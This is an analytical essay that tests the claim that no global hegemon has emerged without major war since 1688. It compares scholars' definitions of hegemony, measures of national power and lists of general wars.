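# Hegemonic transitions and great-power war since 1688: what the historical record shows

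## The claim and the wars it refers to

For about five centuries, a handful of great powers have competed for influence over the rest of the world. A great power is a state strong enough to fight any other state and with interests beyond its own region. Occasionally one has become strong enough to lead the others and set many of the rules under which they trade and negotiate. Scholars of international relations call such a state a hegemon, and the replacement of one hegemon by another a hegemonic transition. Britain is usually said to have been the hegemon in the nineteenth century, and the United States since 1945. Both gained this position around the time of very large wars, which led to the claim that no new global hegemon has emerged without a major war since 1688.

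No known author wrote the sentence in exactly those words, but several scholars have published something close to it. Rosecrance (2012), a political scientist, counted thirteen cases since 1500 in which a great power approached or passed a hegemonic leader in economic or military strength, and wrote that "all but three ended in major war". The exceptions are the United States passing Britain around 1890, Japan passing the Soviet Union economically in 1983, and the end of the Cold War. (The Japanese case is odd, since neither country was then the world's leading state.) The sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein came closer to the claim. He recognised three hegemonies, Dutch, British and American, and Goldstein (1988), in *The War/Hegemony Debate 2*, quotes him as writing that each "was secured by a thirty-year-long world war". Modelski (1995), in *The Evolution of Global Politics*, held that states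 have reached world leadership "by winning those wars". The magazine Providence (2019), reviewing Kori Schake's *Safe Passage*, a history of how Britain gave way to the United States, said that every earlier hegemonic transition had required force.

The claim has five parts: "new", "global hegemon", "emerged", "without major war" and "since 1688". Each has more than one reasonable meaning, and which cases count depends on the meaning chosen.

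### The wars since 1688

| War or period | Dates | Main sides | Who led afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine Years' War | 1688–1697 | France against England, the Dutch Republic, Austria, Spain and Savoy | No single state; France was still the strongest on land |
| War of the Spanish Succession | 1701–1714 | France and its ally on the Spanish throne against Britain, the Dutch Republic and Austria | Britain at sea; nobody on the continent |
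| Seven Years' War | 1756–1763 | Britain and Prussia against France, Austria, Russia and, late on, Spain | Britain, with a wider lead overseas |
| French Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars | 1792–1815 | France against changing coalitions of Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia | Britain |
| First World War | 1914–1918 | Germany, Austria-Hungary and the Ottoman Empire against France, Britain, Russia, Italy and, from 1917, the United States | Nobody clearly; the United States had the means and declined the role |
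| Second World War | 1939–1945 | Germany, Japan and Italy against Britain, France, China, the Soviet Union and the United States | The United States, with the Soviet Union as its rival |
| Cold War | about 1947–1991 | The United States and its allies against the Soviet Union and its allies, with no general war | The United States |
| Since 1991 | to the present | No general war | The United States alone at first; its position is now in dispute |

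Louis XIV of France was the common enemy in the first two wars, and neither ended in his complete defeat. The larger change took place inside the coalition against him. The English navy took over most of the fighting at sea, while the Dutch concentrated on the land campaigns and neglected their fleet. Modelski, in an earlier work that Goldstein quotes, called the result "the effective transfer of global power" to Britain. Britain had replaced its own ally as leader, just as the United States replaced Britain in the twentieth century. The challengers, France and Germany, lost, and in both cases, as Rasler and Thompson point out in *Global War and the Political Economy of Structural Change*, the junior partner at the start of the war was the senior partner by the end of it.

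The Seven Years' War is harder to classify. The fighting reached North America and India, and Britain gained Canada and a much stronger position in Asia. But Britain already led at sea, so no new leader emerged, and Rasler and Thompson leave the war off their list of global wars. They argue that French strength had generally been declining since an English and Dutch fleet defeated the French navy in 1692, which kept the mid-century fighting from becoming a full struggle for supremacy.

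Scholars widely agree that the wars of 1792–1815 were such a struggle. *The Theory of Hegemonic War* (Gilpin 1988) treats them as the climax of nearly a century of limited wars between Britain and France. Revolutionary France raised mass armies that its enemies could not at first match in size, and Britain and its allies took more than twenty years to defeat it. The Vienna settlement of 1815 created a balance among the continental powers, while British naval power supported an increasingly open world economy.

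Modelski, Wallerstein and Gilpin all treat the two world wars as one long conflict with a pause in the middle. The pause matters for the claim because victory in 1918 did not produce a new leader. The United States rejected President Woodrow Wilson's plan for a new international order, and no country took the lead for another twenty years. Modelski dated the final step in the transition to 1947, two years after the fighting stopped, when the United States committed itself to supporting and rebuilding Europe through the Truman Doctrine and the Marshall Plan.

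After that the sequence of general wars stops. The United States and the Soviet Union armed themselves with nuclear weapons and backed opposite sides in regional wars, but they never fought each other in a general war. The Soviet Union gave up its satellites in eastern Europe and then dissolved in 1991. For the next decade the United States "had no peer", as James Lindsay writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Rising Threat of Great Power War and the Lessons of 1914* (2026). Lynch and Hoffman (2020), in *Past Eras of Great Power Competition*, date the period in which it stood alone to 1992–2008. Some historians now consider that period over. One of them, Odd Arne Westad, describes a multipolar world, meaning one with more than two leading powers, in a book that Milanovic (2026) reviews in *Lions of today, sheep of tomorrow*. No other state has yet taken over the American position,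 though, so the years since 1991 may include a decline but not a completed succession.

### Why the count begins in 1688

In November 1688 William of Orange, the leading figure in the Dutch Republic, landed in England with an army. King James II fled, and early the next year William took the throne as William III, jointly with his wife Mary. France had already invaded the Rhineland that autumn, and in 1689 William brought England into the coalition against Louis XIV. Between then and 1815 the two countries fought six major wars against each other, counting the Revolutionary and Napoleonic wars as one. The Victorian historian John Seeley called this rivalry a "hundred years' war". This makes 1688 a natural starting point for an account that begins with the rise of Britain.

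There is also a theory with a place for that year. Modelski divided modern history into cycles of roughly a century, each of which opened with a "global war" that settled which state would lead. Goldstein gives his list:

- 1494–1517, won by Portugal
- 1579–1609, won by the Netherlands
- 1688–1713, won by Britain
- 1792–1815, won by Britain again
- 1914–1945, won by the United States

The date in the claim fits this list better than it fits any rival list. Gilpin recognised only three hegemonic wars in the modern world: the Thirty Years' War of 1618–48, the wars of 1792–1815, and the struggle that began in 1914. He thought that European wars between 1648 and the French Revolution tended to be limited in scale, so on his view no hegemonic war began in 1688. Wallerstein chose the same three wars.

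Starting in 1494 would add Portugal and the Netherlands to Modelski's new leaders and add two more global wars. Starting in 1815 would leave one new leader, the United States, and one long war, the war of 1914–45.

An earlier start would also include a case that ended peacefully. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, the collection of cases on which Graham Allison based his warning about rising and ruling powers, begins with Spain's challenge to Portugal in the late fifteenth century, which the two settled by treaty in 1494. This case would break the pattern only if Spain then became a global hegemon. Modelski thought it did not, because Spain "never developed a truly global outlook".

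### The other four parts

Including only wars that produced a new hegemon shortens the list. Modelski counts three global wars since 1688 but only two new leaders, because Britain won twice. If a hegemon is new only when it has not led before, the wars against Napoleon are excluded, although they are probably the clearest example of a war for supremacy before the twentieth century. Following Wallerstein would keep 1792–1815 and exclude 1688–1713 instead, since on his dates Britain was not yet hegemonic in the eighteenth century. Both approaches give two new hegemons, Britain and the United States, but they link Britain's rise to wars a hundred years apart.

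The count could be lower than two. O'Brien's *The Myth of Anglophone Succession* argues that no state since Rome, including Britain, has dominated others by force and consent on the scale that the United States has since 1941. If he is right, the United States is the only case of a "global hegemon", so there is no pattern to explain.

It is hard to date when a hegemon "emerged", because states gain power over decades. William Thompson measured the great powers' naval strength year by year, and Goldstein reports the results. England overtook the Netherlands in 1676, twelve years before the count begins, but did not hold more than half of the total until 1719. The United States overtook Britain at sea in 1941 and passed the halfway mark in 1944. Economic measures put the American rise much earlier, and Rosecrance places it in 1890. If a hegemon emerges when it overtakes the old leader, then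 England emerged before the wars with Louis XIV, and the United States, at least economically, before the world wars. If it emerges when it takes charge, both emerged at the end of a long war, and the claim looks much stronger.

The remaining phrase, "without major war", does not specify who has to be fighting whom. Rosecrance lists the transition from Britain to the United States among his peaceful exceptions because the two countries did not fight each other. Wallerstein lists it as a hegemony secured by world war because the Americans gained their position by defeating Germany. Both descriptions are correct. Providence treats the Suez crisis of 1956 as a moment when the United States could enforce its rules on Britain without violence. That is also correct, but the general war that had weakened Britain had ended eleven years earlier. The American case therefore contradicts the claim if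 it means war between the old leader and the new one, but not if it means a general war at some point during the transition.

### A description, a forecast or a causal law

The claim may be meant only as a description of what has happened so far. Checking a description requires agreed definitions and a complete list of cases, and a single clear exception would refute it. The most serious candidate is 1991. If the United States became a global hegemon only when its one rival, the Soviet Union, collapsed, then a new global hegemon emerged without a general war and the description is false. The description holds if the United States was already hegemonic in 1945, because then no new hegemon emerged in 1991.

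Even if the description is true, it makes war only a necessary condition for a new hegemon, so any number of great wars could still have produced none. The political scientist Jack Levy compared different scholars' lists of general wars, meaning wars that involve most of the great powers and could decide which of them dominates. His comparison, which Goldstein reprints, covers twelve wars since 1494, seven of which began in 1688 or later. Only two new hegemons emerged in that period, which is few for seven candidate wars, even if the world wars count as one.

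Two or three past cases cannot support a forecast that the next hegemon will also emerge through a major war unless there is some reason to expect the next case to resemble them. Schake's warning about China, as Providence reports it, offers such a reason. Britain could accept American leadership because the two countries shared political ideals, and the United States and China do not. That argument rests on the comparison between the countries, and the number of earlier wars adds little to it.

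Some of the pattern's firmest believers did not extend it into the future. Modelski thought that global wars had worked rather like elections, choosing a leader and a set of policies, and that a less destructive procedure could replace them. He expected a formal, federal global organisation to gradually absorb the leader's role later in the twenty-first century. Gilpin was more pessimistic about war but no more willing to predict it. He compared the theory of hegemonic war to the theory of evolution because it helps to explain what has happened but cannot be used to forecast when such a war will come or what will follow.

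The third possibility is a causal law, which could run in either direction. Gilpin, who took the idea from Thucydides, argued that states grow at different speeds until the existing order no longer matches the distribution of power, and war follows. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies this idea to artificial intelligence, which could make the balance of power hard to judge and leave states afraid that a rival will overtake them. Testing Gilpin's version means comparing all the cases in which power shifted, including those that passed peacefully, with periods in which it did not. Modelski's remark about winning wars suggests the reverse, that war produces leadership. Supporting that claim would require evidence that the winner owed its position to the war and would not have reached it anyway through economic growth.

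Rasler and Thompson think that growth and global war drive each other. Their list of wars needs some care as evidence because they call a war "global" only if it led to a new phase of concentrated power and leadership, which makes it true by definition that global wars produce leaders.

Wohlforth (2014), in *Hegemonic decline and hegemonic war revisited*, writes that most scholars of international relations gave up long ago on finding any simple causal link between how power is distributed and whether states fight or cooperate. A conditional link is still possible, and Rosecrance proposed one. He argued that peace depends on whether the declining state gives way to the rising one's demands, as he thought Britain did with the Americans around 1900, and on whether the side that favours peace is much stronger, as the West was against the Soviet Union in 1989.

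## What counts as a global hegemon

The number of cases that support the claim depends mostly on how "hegemon" is defined. The political scientist Charles Doran used "hegemony" for failed bids for supremacy, such as Napoleon's. Most other writers, including Goldstein in *The War/Hegemony Debate 2*, use it for the country that became dominant after such a bid, which in Napoleon's case was Britain. These writers still disagree about what a hegemon has to lead in and whether it also has to use that lead.

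### The strongest state and the rule-maker

A. F. K. Organski, who set out the idea of power transitions in 1958, pictured world politics as a pyramid with a single dominant nation at the top. He and Jacek Kugler later measured national power by gross national product, the value of what a country's residents produce in a year. The Dutch Republic does badly on this test, because France had roughly ten times as many people and a much larger economy. France also had more people and a larger economy than Britain in 1713 and 1763, but by a smaller margin. By 1815 Britain was industrialising ahead of every other country, which gives it a reasonable claim to the top of the pyramid. The United States had the largest economy in the world by 1918, so on size alone it was already the dominant nation, whether or not it sought that role.

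Gilpin thought that a hegemon also had to govern. In his account, Britain and then the United States created and enforced the rules of an open world economy. This definition excludes eighteenth-century Britain, which competed with France under rules that neither country had set, and the United States of 1918. The economist Charles Kindleberger, who had a similar idea of leadership, thought that between the wars Britain was unable to lead and the United States was unwilling. In 1991 American rules spread to much of the former Soviet bloc, but the United States had written most of them in the 1940s, so by Gilpin's test no new hegemon emerged that year.

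It is hard to show that the leading state was responsible for the order that existed in its time. Timothy McKeown, whom Goldstein quotes, doubted that it was responsible in the case of trade. He suggested that countries open their markets when the world is prosperous and close them in depressions, with or without a hegemon.

Defining a hegemon by its rules also biases the evidence on whether hegemonic transitions are linked to war. Governments tend to rewrite international rules at the end of large wars, so anyone using this definition will tend to find new hegemons then.

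### Half the world's warships

Modelski and Thompson used a numerical test, and Rasler and Thompson give its thresholds. A "global power" needs at least 10 per cent of the world's naval capability and must use it beyond its own neighbourhood, while a "world power" needs at least 50 per cent. Nine states have qualified as global powers since 1494, and Portugal, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States have also qualified as world powers.

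The components of the total change with technology. For the sixteenth century, Modelski and Thompson counted armed, state-owned ships that could cross an ocean. For the period from 1655, they counted ships of the line, raising the minimum number of guns from 30 to 60 over the following century. They then added naval spending, later switched to counting battleships, and for the period after 1945 combined aircraft carriers, nuclear attack submarines and sea-based nuclear warheads.

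The 50 per cent figure is right, but the leaders met it less often than the list of four suggests. Thompson's 1984 series, which Goldstein reproduces, gives the individual years:

- The Dutch Republic passed the previous leader in 1602 and held more than half of the total in 1608–19, then on and off until 1642.
- Britain held more than half in 1719–23 and then not again until 1809. It therefore met the test soon after the peace of 1713 but failed it in 1763, at the end of a war that it had won.
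- After 1815 Britain was above the line until 1834, and only occasionally after that. In the hundred years from 1815 to 1914 it held a majority in thirty.
- The United States failed the test in 1918 and did not meet it until late in the Second World War.

So the threshold identifies peaks in naval power, not a century of continuous dominance. Under a strict reading, Britain would have lost and regained its status as hegemon half a dozen times.

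The figures have also changed. Mandle (2025), in *Modelski's Long Cycle Revisited*, cites Modelski and Thompson's 1988 book, which puts Britain's naval share at 66 per cent in 1816 and 58 per cent in 1865. Thompson's earlier list of majorities does not include 1865. Brian Crisher and Mark Souva's rival dataset, which uses the tonnage of a much wider range of fighting ships, puts Britain at only 28.5 per cent in 1865. The American figures depend less on such choices, at least in the 1940s. Mandle reports 61.3 per cent for 1945 and 71.8 per cent for 1949.

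In *The Non-global Powers*, Modelski and Thompson (1988) admit that they had "definite expectations" about which states would qualify, which raises the suspicion that the test was built to produce the expected answer. They add, fairly, that anyone who knew the history would have expected Britain to lead at sea in the nineteenth century and the United States after 1945. The suspicion is harder to dismiss for the eighteenth century, when Britain's majority lasted five years but the theory needs a full British cycle.

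### The long cycle

The naval test is part of Modelski's theory of century-long cycles, and Rasler and Thompson explain how a cycle works. A cluster of new industries or trade routes appears first in one economy and sets off a burst of growth. The profits pay for a navy that can protect its commerce around the world. Other countries copy the innovations, the old leader's advantage shrinks, and a struggle over the succession follows. Victory then helps the winner achieve a second burst of growth. In the United States, steel, chemicals and electrical goods drove the first burst, and cars, aircraft and electronics drove the second.

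Each cycle has four phases, and Rasler and Thompson date them as follows.

| Leader | Global war | World power | Loss of legitimacy | Power disperses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, first cycle | 1688–1714 | 1714–40 | 1740–63 | 1763–92 |
| Britain, second cycle | 1792–1815 | 1815–50 | 1850–73 | 1873–1914 |
| United States | 1914–45 | 1945–73 | 1973–2000 | 2000–30 |

On this timetable, British power began to disperse in 1763, although Britain had just taken Canada from France. The year 1991 is not a turning point and falls in the middle of a phase of American decline. The next decisive phase runs from 2030 to 2050. Rasler and Thompson call it both "global war" and "macrodecision", and the second term does not specify how the next leader would emerge.

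The cycle's regularity is its least convincing feature, and one can accept the naval figures without it. Modelski's early version tied each cycle to two long waves of economic growth, but Goldstein objects that Modelski never explained why there should be two. By 1984 Modelski and Thompson were both treating the political and economic cycles as separate processes. Rasler and Thompson later linked them again, using statistical tests on nineteenth- and twentieth-century data. Those tests cover only the British and American periods, so they cannot show that the same mechanism operated in 1688.

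### A lead in production, commerce and finance

For Wallerstein, a hegemon was a state so far ahead of the other great powers that it "can largely impose its rules and its wishes", at the very least by veto. Such a state's advantage starts in the economy, where its farms and factories become more efficient than anyone else's, followed by its merchants and then its banks. Eventually its firms can outbid foreign competitors in their home markets. The hegemon later loses its lead in the same order, and Wallerstein counted it as hegemonic only while it led in production, trade and finance at the same time.

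That makes hegemony rare and short. Wallerstein's approximate dates, as Goldstein gives them, are 1625–72 for the Dutch Republic, 1815–73 for Britain and 1945–67 for the United States. By one estimate, three-quarters of Europe's seagoing merchant ships sailed under the Dutch flag around 1660, but the Dutch period ended before 1688. In this scheme, Britain was still competing with France for the succession in 1713 and 1763, as the United States was with Germany in 1918, and American hegemony had been over for twenty-four years by 1991.

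Chase-Dunn and Zhai (2025) work in the same tradition but see the end of the Cold War differently. In *The Rise and Decline of U.S. Hegemony In Evolutionary Perspective*, they write that the fall of the Soviet Union left the United States as the only superpower, for the first time in the modern system. By then, the U.S. share of world output had been falling for decades. 1991 therefore marks the start of U.S. hegemony if a hegemon is a state with no military rival, but it is too late a date if a hegemon is the most efficient economy.

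Some writers deal with this by using two words. Boswell, in *American World Empire or Declining Hegemony*, calls the ability to project military power around the world "leadership", and keeps "hegemony" for a state whose growth the rest of the world economy depends on. Mandle makes a similar distinction. He also mentions a stricter standard, under which a hegemon must score twice as high as its nearest competitor on an index of income per head and sea power. He assumes that the United States no longer meets that standard but is still the world leader.

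I would not put much weight on Wallerstein's exact years either.

In 1979 Immanuel Wallerstein and Terence Hopkins listed four hegemonies, beginning with the Habsburgs. By 1983 Wallerstein had dropped the Habsburgs, leaving three. His colleague Nicole Bousquet thought that the mature phase of American hegemony began only in 1960.

### No hegemon at all

*The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), by John Mearsheimer, sets the strictest standard. It defines a hegemon as the only great power in its system, so strong that no other state could put up a serious fight against it. No state has ever been a global hegemon by this definition. Nineteenth-century Britain shared Europe with France, Russia, Austria and Prussia and could not have conquered any of them. The United States dominates the western hemisphere, which makes it a regional hegemon, and Mearsheimer considered it the only one in modern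 history.

His main reason is that armies find it very hard to cross an ocean and invade a great power that is waiting for them, so even the strongest state cannot control distant continents. He allows one unlikely exception, a state that could destroy its rivals with nuclear weapons without fear of retaliation.

By Mearsheimer's definition, there has never been a hegemonic transition, so the claim about transitions since 1688 is true only because there are no cases that could contradict it. His definition is sensible for asking whether a state could conquer the world, but it is less useful for assessing this claim, because the people who make it plainly have Britain and the United States in mind.

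### Whether Britain ever held a position like America's

In *The Governance of Globalization*, O'Brien (2003) accepts that the United States has been a hegemon but denies that Britain was. He thinks "primacy" better describes Britain's position, and he defends this view by comparing what the two governments did.

He writes that no European state at the Congress of Vienna in 1815 looked to Britain to act as hegemon, and that British ministers never presumed to do so. Lord Castlereagh, the foreign secretary, negotiated a political settlement, but nobody tried to rebuild the international economy. By contrast, American officials were planning a new economic and political order years before the Second World War ended.

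Trade is usually the best evidence for British hegemony. O'Brien argues that Britain opened its own market in the 1840s to settle domestic quarrels over grain and taxation. It then promoted free trade through treaties for about three decades. When protectionism revived after the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, British governments kept their own market open and hoped others would follow. They had given up the threat of retaliation, which the United States has used freely.

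The contrast between Britain and the United States is sharper in money. The Bank of England was a private corporation that accepted no responsibility for the world's monetary system, and foreign central banks on the gold standard largely set their own policies. The Bretton Woods agreement of 1944 formally made the dollar the world's key currency. Foreigners' willingness to hold dollars then helped Washington run deficits and pay for forces overseas, whereas Victorian governments were expected to balance their budgets. Britain's navy was equal to any two rivals combined, but it had an enormous empire to defend, and Victorian governments repeatedly gave way to the United States in disputes in the Americas.

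Other scholars see more resemblance between Britain and the United States. Mandle credits Britain with leading the settlement at Vienna and using its navy to carry out new rules of trade. In *Patterns of Empire*, the subject of Hyslop's *Comparative Historical Sociology and Transnational History*, the sociologist Julian Go argues that British and American power developed in very similar ways and that both countries often denied having an empire. Go's argument is mostly compatible with O'Brien's, because two states can treat weaker peoples alike while having very different amounts of influence over other great powers.

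O'Brien makes a good case that British leadership was narrower than American leadership, but it is less clear that a hegemon must lead as broadly as the United States did. He calls the United States a hegemon even during the more than four decades when the Soviet Union stayed outside the American order, so he does not require universal compliance himself. His evidence is a better reason to doubt that British hegemony began in 1815, the usual date, than to deny that Britain was a hegemon. If Britain became a hegemon by setting the rules of trade, it did so between the 1840s and the 1860s, a generation after the defeat of Napoleon. The link between its hegemony and a general war is then much looser than the usual date suggests.

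### How scholars measure power

Some scholars judge a state's power by whether it can control other states or get the outcomes it wants. Counting resources is still the main method, according to *Multi and Double Variable Evaluations for Measuring State Capability* (2024), and different ways of counting can give very different results. The resources counted can also fit the definition of a hegemon poorly. Patel, Hansmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *American hegemony at a critical juncture, lessons from history's great powers*, define a hegemon by its capacity, its will to lead and the consent of its followers, but compare 29 past powers by the land area each controlled.

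**CINC.** The Composite Index of National Capability comes from the Correlates of War project, an academic collection of data on states and wars. It is the average of a state's share of the world total on six indicators:

CINC = (military spending + military personnel + energy consumption + iron and steel production + urban population + total population) ÷ 6

Each item in the brackets is a share between 0 and 1, so a state that held the world's entire total of every item would score 1. The index combines military, industrial and demographic strength, and researchers can apply the same formula to any country and year with data. But the equal weights are arbitrary. An extra ten percentage points of the world's population raise the score as much as an extra ten points of its military spending. Partly for this reason, China has scored higher than the United States on CINC since the 1990s. Mandle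 also cites research by Robert Carroll and Brenton Kenkel in which CINC was only marginally better than chance at predicting who won wars.

**Gross domestic product (GDP)** measures the output from which a state must ultimately pay for its forces, and estimates for the larger countries go back to 1820 or earlier. It can overstate the power of a country with a very large, poor population, which can produce a great deal but consume nearly all of it. China lost the Opium Wars of the mid-nineteenth century even though its GDP was more than twice Britain's. Britain never had the world's largest economy. On the figures that Chase-Dunn and Zhai use, the United States passed both China and India by 1888, so it took first place from an Asian country. GDP shows a transition from Britain to the United States only if the comparison leaves out China.

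**Naval shares.** A state cannot protect trade or send armies overseas without a navy, and Modelski found that after every global war, the largest naval power in the winning coalition became the world leader. But ships cannot occupy territory, and defeating Napoleon took the Russian campaign and Wellington's army as well as Trafalgar. Naval shares are also a poor measure of strength on the European continent, where Levy thinks the important contest took place.

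**GDP multiplied by GDP per head.** Beckley, in *The Power of Nations*, argues that population and GDP are misleading because they ignore what a country must spend on itself. He would compare countries by their assets minus their liabilities. Nobody has complete accounts of these for past centuries, so he uses GDP multiplied by GDP per head instead, with GDP per head as a proxy for efficiency, as ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled* explains. The Strategy Bridge's *The Topography of Geopolitics* traces the idea to the economic historian Paul Bairoch.

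This measure has the advantage of putting Britain well ahead of China in the Opium Wars. But it does not subtract anything. It equals GDP squared divided by population, so if two countries have equal GDPs, the one with half as many people scores twice as high. No one has shown that this penalty for population is the right size. In tests by Souva that Mandle reports, net resources correctly predicted the winner in 69 per cent of wars between pairs of states, compared with 71 per cent for naval tonnage, 75 per cent for military spending and 80 per cent for a broader index of actual weapons. These percentages are only indirect evidence about hegemony, because leading the international system differs from winning a war against one opponent.

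### When the United States overtook Britain

The choice of measure makes a large difference to the best-known transition of all.

| Measure | When the United States passed Britain | Details |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 1850 | Britain without its empire |
| GDP multiplied by GDP per head | Between 1850 and 1900 | Inferred from the two GDP series |
| GDP per head | 1900 | Britain without its empire |
| CINC | By 1900 | 18.8 per cent against 17.8 per cent in 1900 |
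| Naval strength | 1941 | More than half of the world total in 1944 |

The GDP dates come from Chase-Dunn and Zhai, who use estimates begun by the economist Angus Maddison. Older versions of those estimates show American total GDP passing Britain's nearer to 1870. Adding the empire to Britain's total would also make the date later, since India alone had a larger economy than the United States in 1850. O'Brien writes that American output exceeded that of Britain, France and Germany combined shortly after the Civil War ended in 1865, but that date looks several decades too early.

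The other two GDP dates imply that the United States passed Britain on Beckley's measure, GDP multiplied by GDP per head, sometime between 1850 and 1900. In 1850 the two economies were about the same size but Britain was richer per head, so Britain ranked higher. By 1900 income per head was about equal and the American economy was much larger, so the United States was ahead.

The United States and Britain had nearly equal CINC scores in 1900. Mandle puts the 1914 scores at 20.6 per cent for the United States, 15.8 per cent for Germany and 13.8 per cent for Britain, so Germany had also passed Britain by then.

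The earliest and latest dates are ninety-one years apart. The United States had passed Britain by every economic measure in the table, and by CINC, before the First World War began, but it did not pass Britain in naval strength until the middle of the Second. The transition therefore happened in peacetime, before the wars, if power means output, but during a war if it means command of the sea.

### How many new hegemons since 1688

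The table below counts a state once, when it first qualifies, so Britain's second cycle does not add to the total. The Dutch Republic does not appear because every definition that includes it puts its rise before 1688. The final row covers the view that a hegemon must have no military rival of comparable strength.

The most common count of global hegemons since 1688 is two, Britain and the United States. Gilpin's definition is probably the closest to what people mean by the term, since it requires a state to both hold power and set the rules. The United States clearly meets nearly every test after 1945, while the case for Britain is weaker.

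| Definition | Britain | United States | New hegemons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organski: the strongest state | From about 1815, leaving out China | By 1918 | 2, or 1 on GDP alone |
| Gilpin: sets and enforces the rules | After 1815 | After 1945 | 2 |
| Modelski and Thompson: half of naval power | From 1714, and again from 1815 | From 1945 | 2 |
| Wallerstein: leads in production, commerce and finance | 1815–73 | 1945–67 | 2 |
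| O'Brien: dominates by force and consent on the American scale | Never | From 1941 | 1 |
| Mearsheimer: the only great power in the world | Never | Never | 0 |
| No military rival of comparable strength | Never | From 1991 | 1 |

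## What counts as a major war, and how far chance could explain the pattern

By most definitions, two new hegemons have emerged since 1688, Britain and the United States, and both became the leading power around the time of a very large war. This is surprising only if very large wars were rare. They were not rare in the eighteenth century, though lists of wars differ on how common they were.

### Three ways to pick out the largest wars

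Jack Levy's list is the easiest to check, because two of his three tests are numerical. In *Theories of General War* (1985), he began with 64 wars since 1495 that had great powers on both sides. To count as a general war, a conflict had to involve at least half of the great powers and kill more than 1,000 of their soldiers in battle for every million people in Europe. At least one side also needed a real chance of a victory that would make it the leading power, or at least bring down the existing one. Twenty-two of the 64 were deadly enough, and ten passed all three tests.

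Gilpin identified hegemonic wars by their scale, aims and methods, but set no thresholds. Such a war draws in nearly every state in the system and decides who will govern it, and the two sides usually fight without limits. By 1984 Modelski required a global war to last 25 to 30 years, to be global in scope, to result from a structural crisis and to produce a new structure of leadership. Levy points out that only the duration and scope are measurable.

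Seven of Levy's ten wars began in 1688 or later, and the table shows which of them the other writers accept. The death rates come from Levy's data, as printed by Goldstein in *Data Analysis 3*. They cover only the great powers' soldiers.

| Levy's general wars since 1688 | Great powers involved | Battle deaths per million Europeans | Modelski and Thompson | Gilpin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine Years' War, 1688–97 | 5 of 7 | 6,939 | Yes, as part of 1688–1713 | No |
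| War of the Spanish Succession, 1701–13 | 5 of 6 | 12,490 | Yes, as part of 1688–1713 | No |
| War of the Austrian Succession, 1739–48 | 6 of 6 | 3,379 | No | No |
| Seven Years' War, 1755–63 | 6 of 6 | 9,118 | No | No |
| French Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars, 1792–1815 | 6 of 6 | About 21,900 | Yes | Yes |
| First World War, 1914–18 | 8 of 8 | 57,616 | Yes, as part of 1914–45 | Yes, as part of 1914–45 |
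| Second World War, 1939–45 | 7 of 7 | 93,665 | Yes, as part of 1914–45 | Yes, as part of 1914–45 |

Historians agree more about the largest wars. Nye writes in *Old Wars Future Wars* that most historians would include at least the Thirty Years' War, the wars of 1792–1815 and the two world wars among those that changed the hierarchy of states.

### Where the lists conflict

The Thirty Years' War of 1618–48 ended before 1688, but it shows how much a theory can influence a list of major wars. Levy, Gilpin and Wallerstein all include it. It killed about two million of the great powers' soldiers and ended Spain's century as the leading power in Europe. Modelski and Thompson leave it out. They date Dutch leadership from 1609, so the war falls in the middle of the Dutch cycle, when their theory allows no global war. A theory with one great war per cycle has trouble fitting in both the Thirty Years'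 War and the Dutch war of independence that came before it, and Levy found no list except his own that clearly included both.

Gilpin and Wallerstein have a similar problem with Louis XIV. *Rethinking “World Wars” Through a World-Systems Lens* (Gürcan, 2025) gives Wallerstein's definition of a world war as a land-based war that involves almost all the major military powers and is very destructive of land and population. By Levy's figures, Louis's three largest wars, the first of which began in 1672, killed about 2.3 million soldiers, more than the Thirty Years' War did. They were mostly land wars against large coalitions. It is hard to see which part of Wallerstein's definition these wars fail to meet.

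The War of the Austrian Succession and the Seven Years' War are the most disputed cases after 1688. Prussia took the rich province of Silesia from Austria in the first, and Austria tried to get it back in the second. Levy counts both as major wars and expected other scholars to object. He defends the choice by noting that every great power fought in each of them, which is not true of the Nine Years' War. The Seven Years' War also killed more soldiers than the Nine Years' War, about 990,000 compared with 680,000, yet of these two Modelski and Thompson count only the Nine Years' War.

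Scholars disagree even on how many wars to count. Van Evera (2018), in *Great Wars of European History, 1740-*, splits the Seven Years' War into a contest between Britain and France, which Britain won, and a continental war over Silesia, which ended in a bloody draw. In 1928, the historian R. B. Mowat instead grouped everything from 1740 to 1763 together.

Levy's own list depends on judgement as well as numbers. The Korean War of 1950–53 passes both of his numerical tests. Four of the six states he counts as great powers fought in it, and its death rate of 6,821 per million was twice that of the War of the Austrian Succession. The Crimean War of 1853–56 also passes both, by a narrower margin. Levy excludes Korea because it did not overturn American leadership or change the system as the earlier defeats of Spain and France had. That seems right, but it means that the claim of no general war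 since 1945 depends on his third test, which has no numerical threshold.

### When the result is part of the definition

Rasler and Thompson's definition of a global war guarantees that such wars produce leaders. Modelski's fourth requirement has the same effect, and so does any definition based on a war's actual consequences, because a large war that changed nothing would not count.

Levy judges a war by what it could have changed at the time, regardless of who won. Germany might have dominated Europe after 1914, so the First World War qualifies even though no new hegemon emerged in 1918. This definition can include general wars that produce no new hegemon, as a fair test must.

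Gilpin's version is harder to test. He wrote that a new power, or a set of powers, "eventually" emerges to govern the system after a hegemonic war. Because this sets no time limit and doesn't require a single leader, almost any outcome would fit. His first modern example, the Thirty Years' War, led to a century and a half of balance-of-power politics without a hegemon.

The same problem affects the decision to treat the two world wars as one. The theory succeeds if they are a single war, but if they are separate, it has to explain why the first produced no new leader. Levy objects that nobody has offered a general rule for combining wars. No list combines the Dutch war with Spain and the Thirty Years' War, although only nine years passed between the Dutch-Spanish truce of 1609 and the start of the Thirty Years' War, compared with twenty-one between the world wars. He adds that the emergence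 of the United States as leader cannot justify combining the world wars, because that is the outcome being tested.

It is easy to see what a consistent rule would do. If every gap of 21 years or less joins two wars together, Levy's seven wars since 1688 become four:

- the wars of Louis XIV, which would now start in 1672
- the mid-century wars of 1739–63
- the wars of 1792–1815
- the world wars of 1914–45

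The mid-century war would then have lasted 24 years, one year longer than the wars of 1792–1815, and would include 17 years of fighting, compared with ten in 1914–45. One reason to leave it out is that it did not produce a new leader. Another, on Rasler and Thompson's account, is that France was no longer strong enough to make a full bid for supremacy. The second reason is legitimate, but it requires a measure of French strength that does not depend on knowing that France lost.

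Rasler and Thompson think that other wars may affect the structure of world politics "perhaps just as closely as global wars". If so, a study restricted to global wars cannot show that global wars are special.

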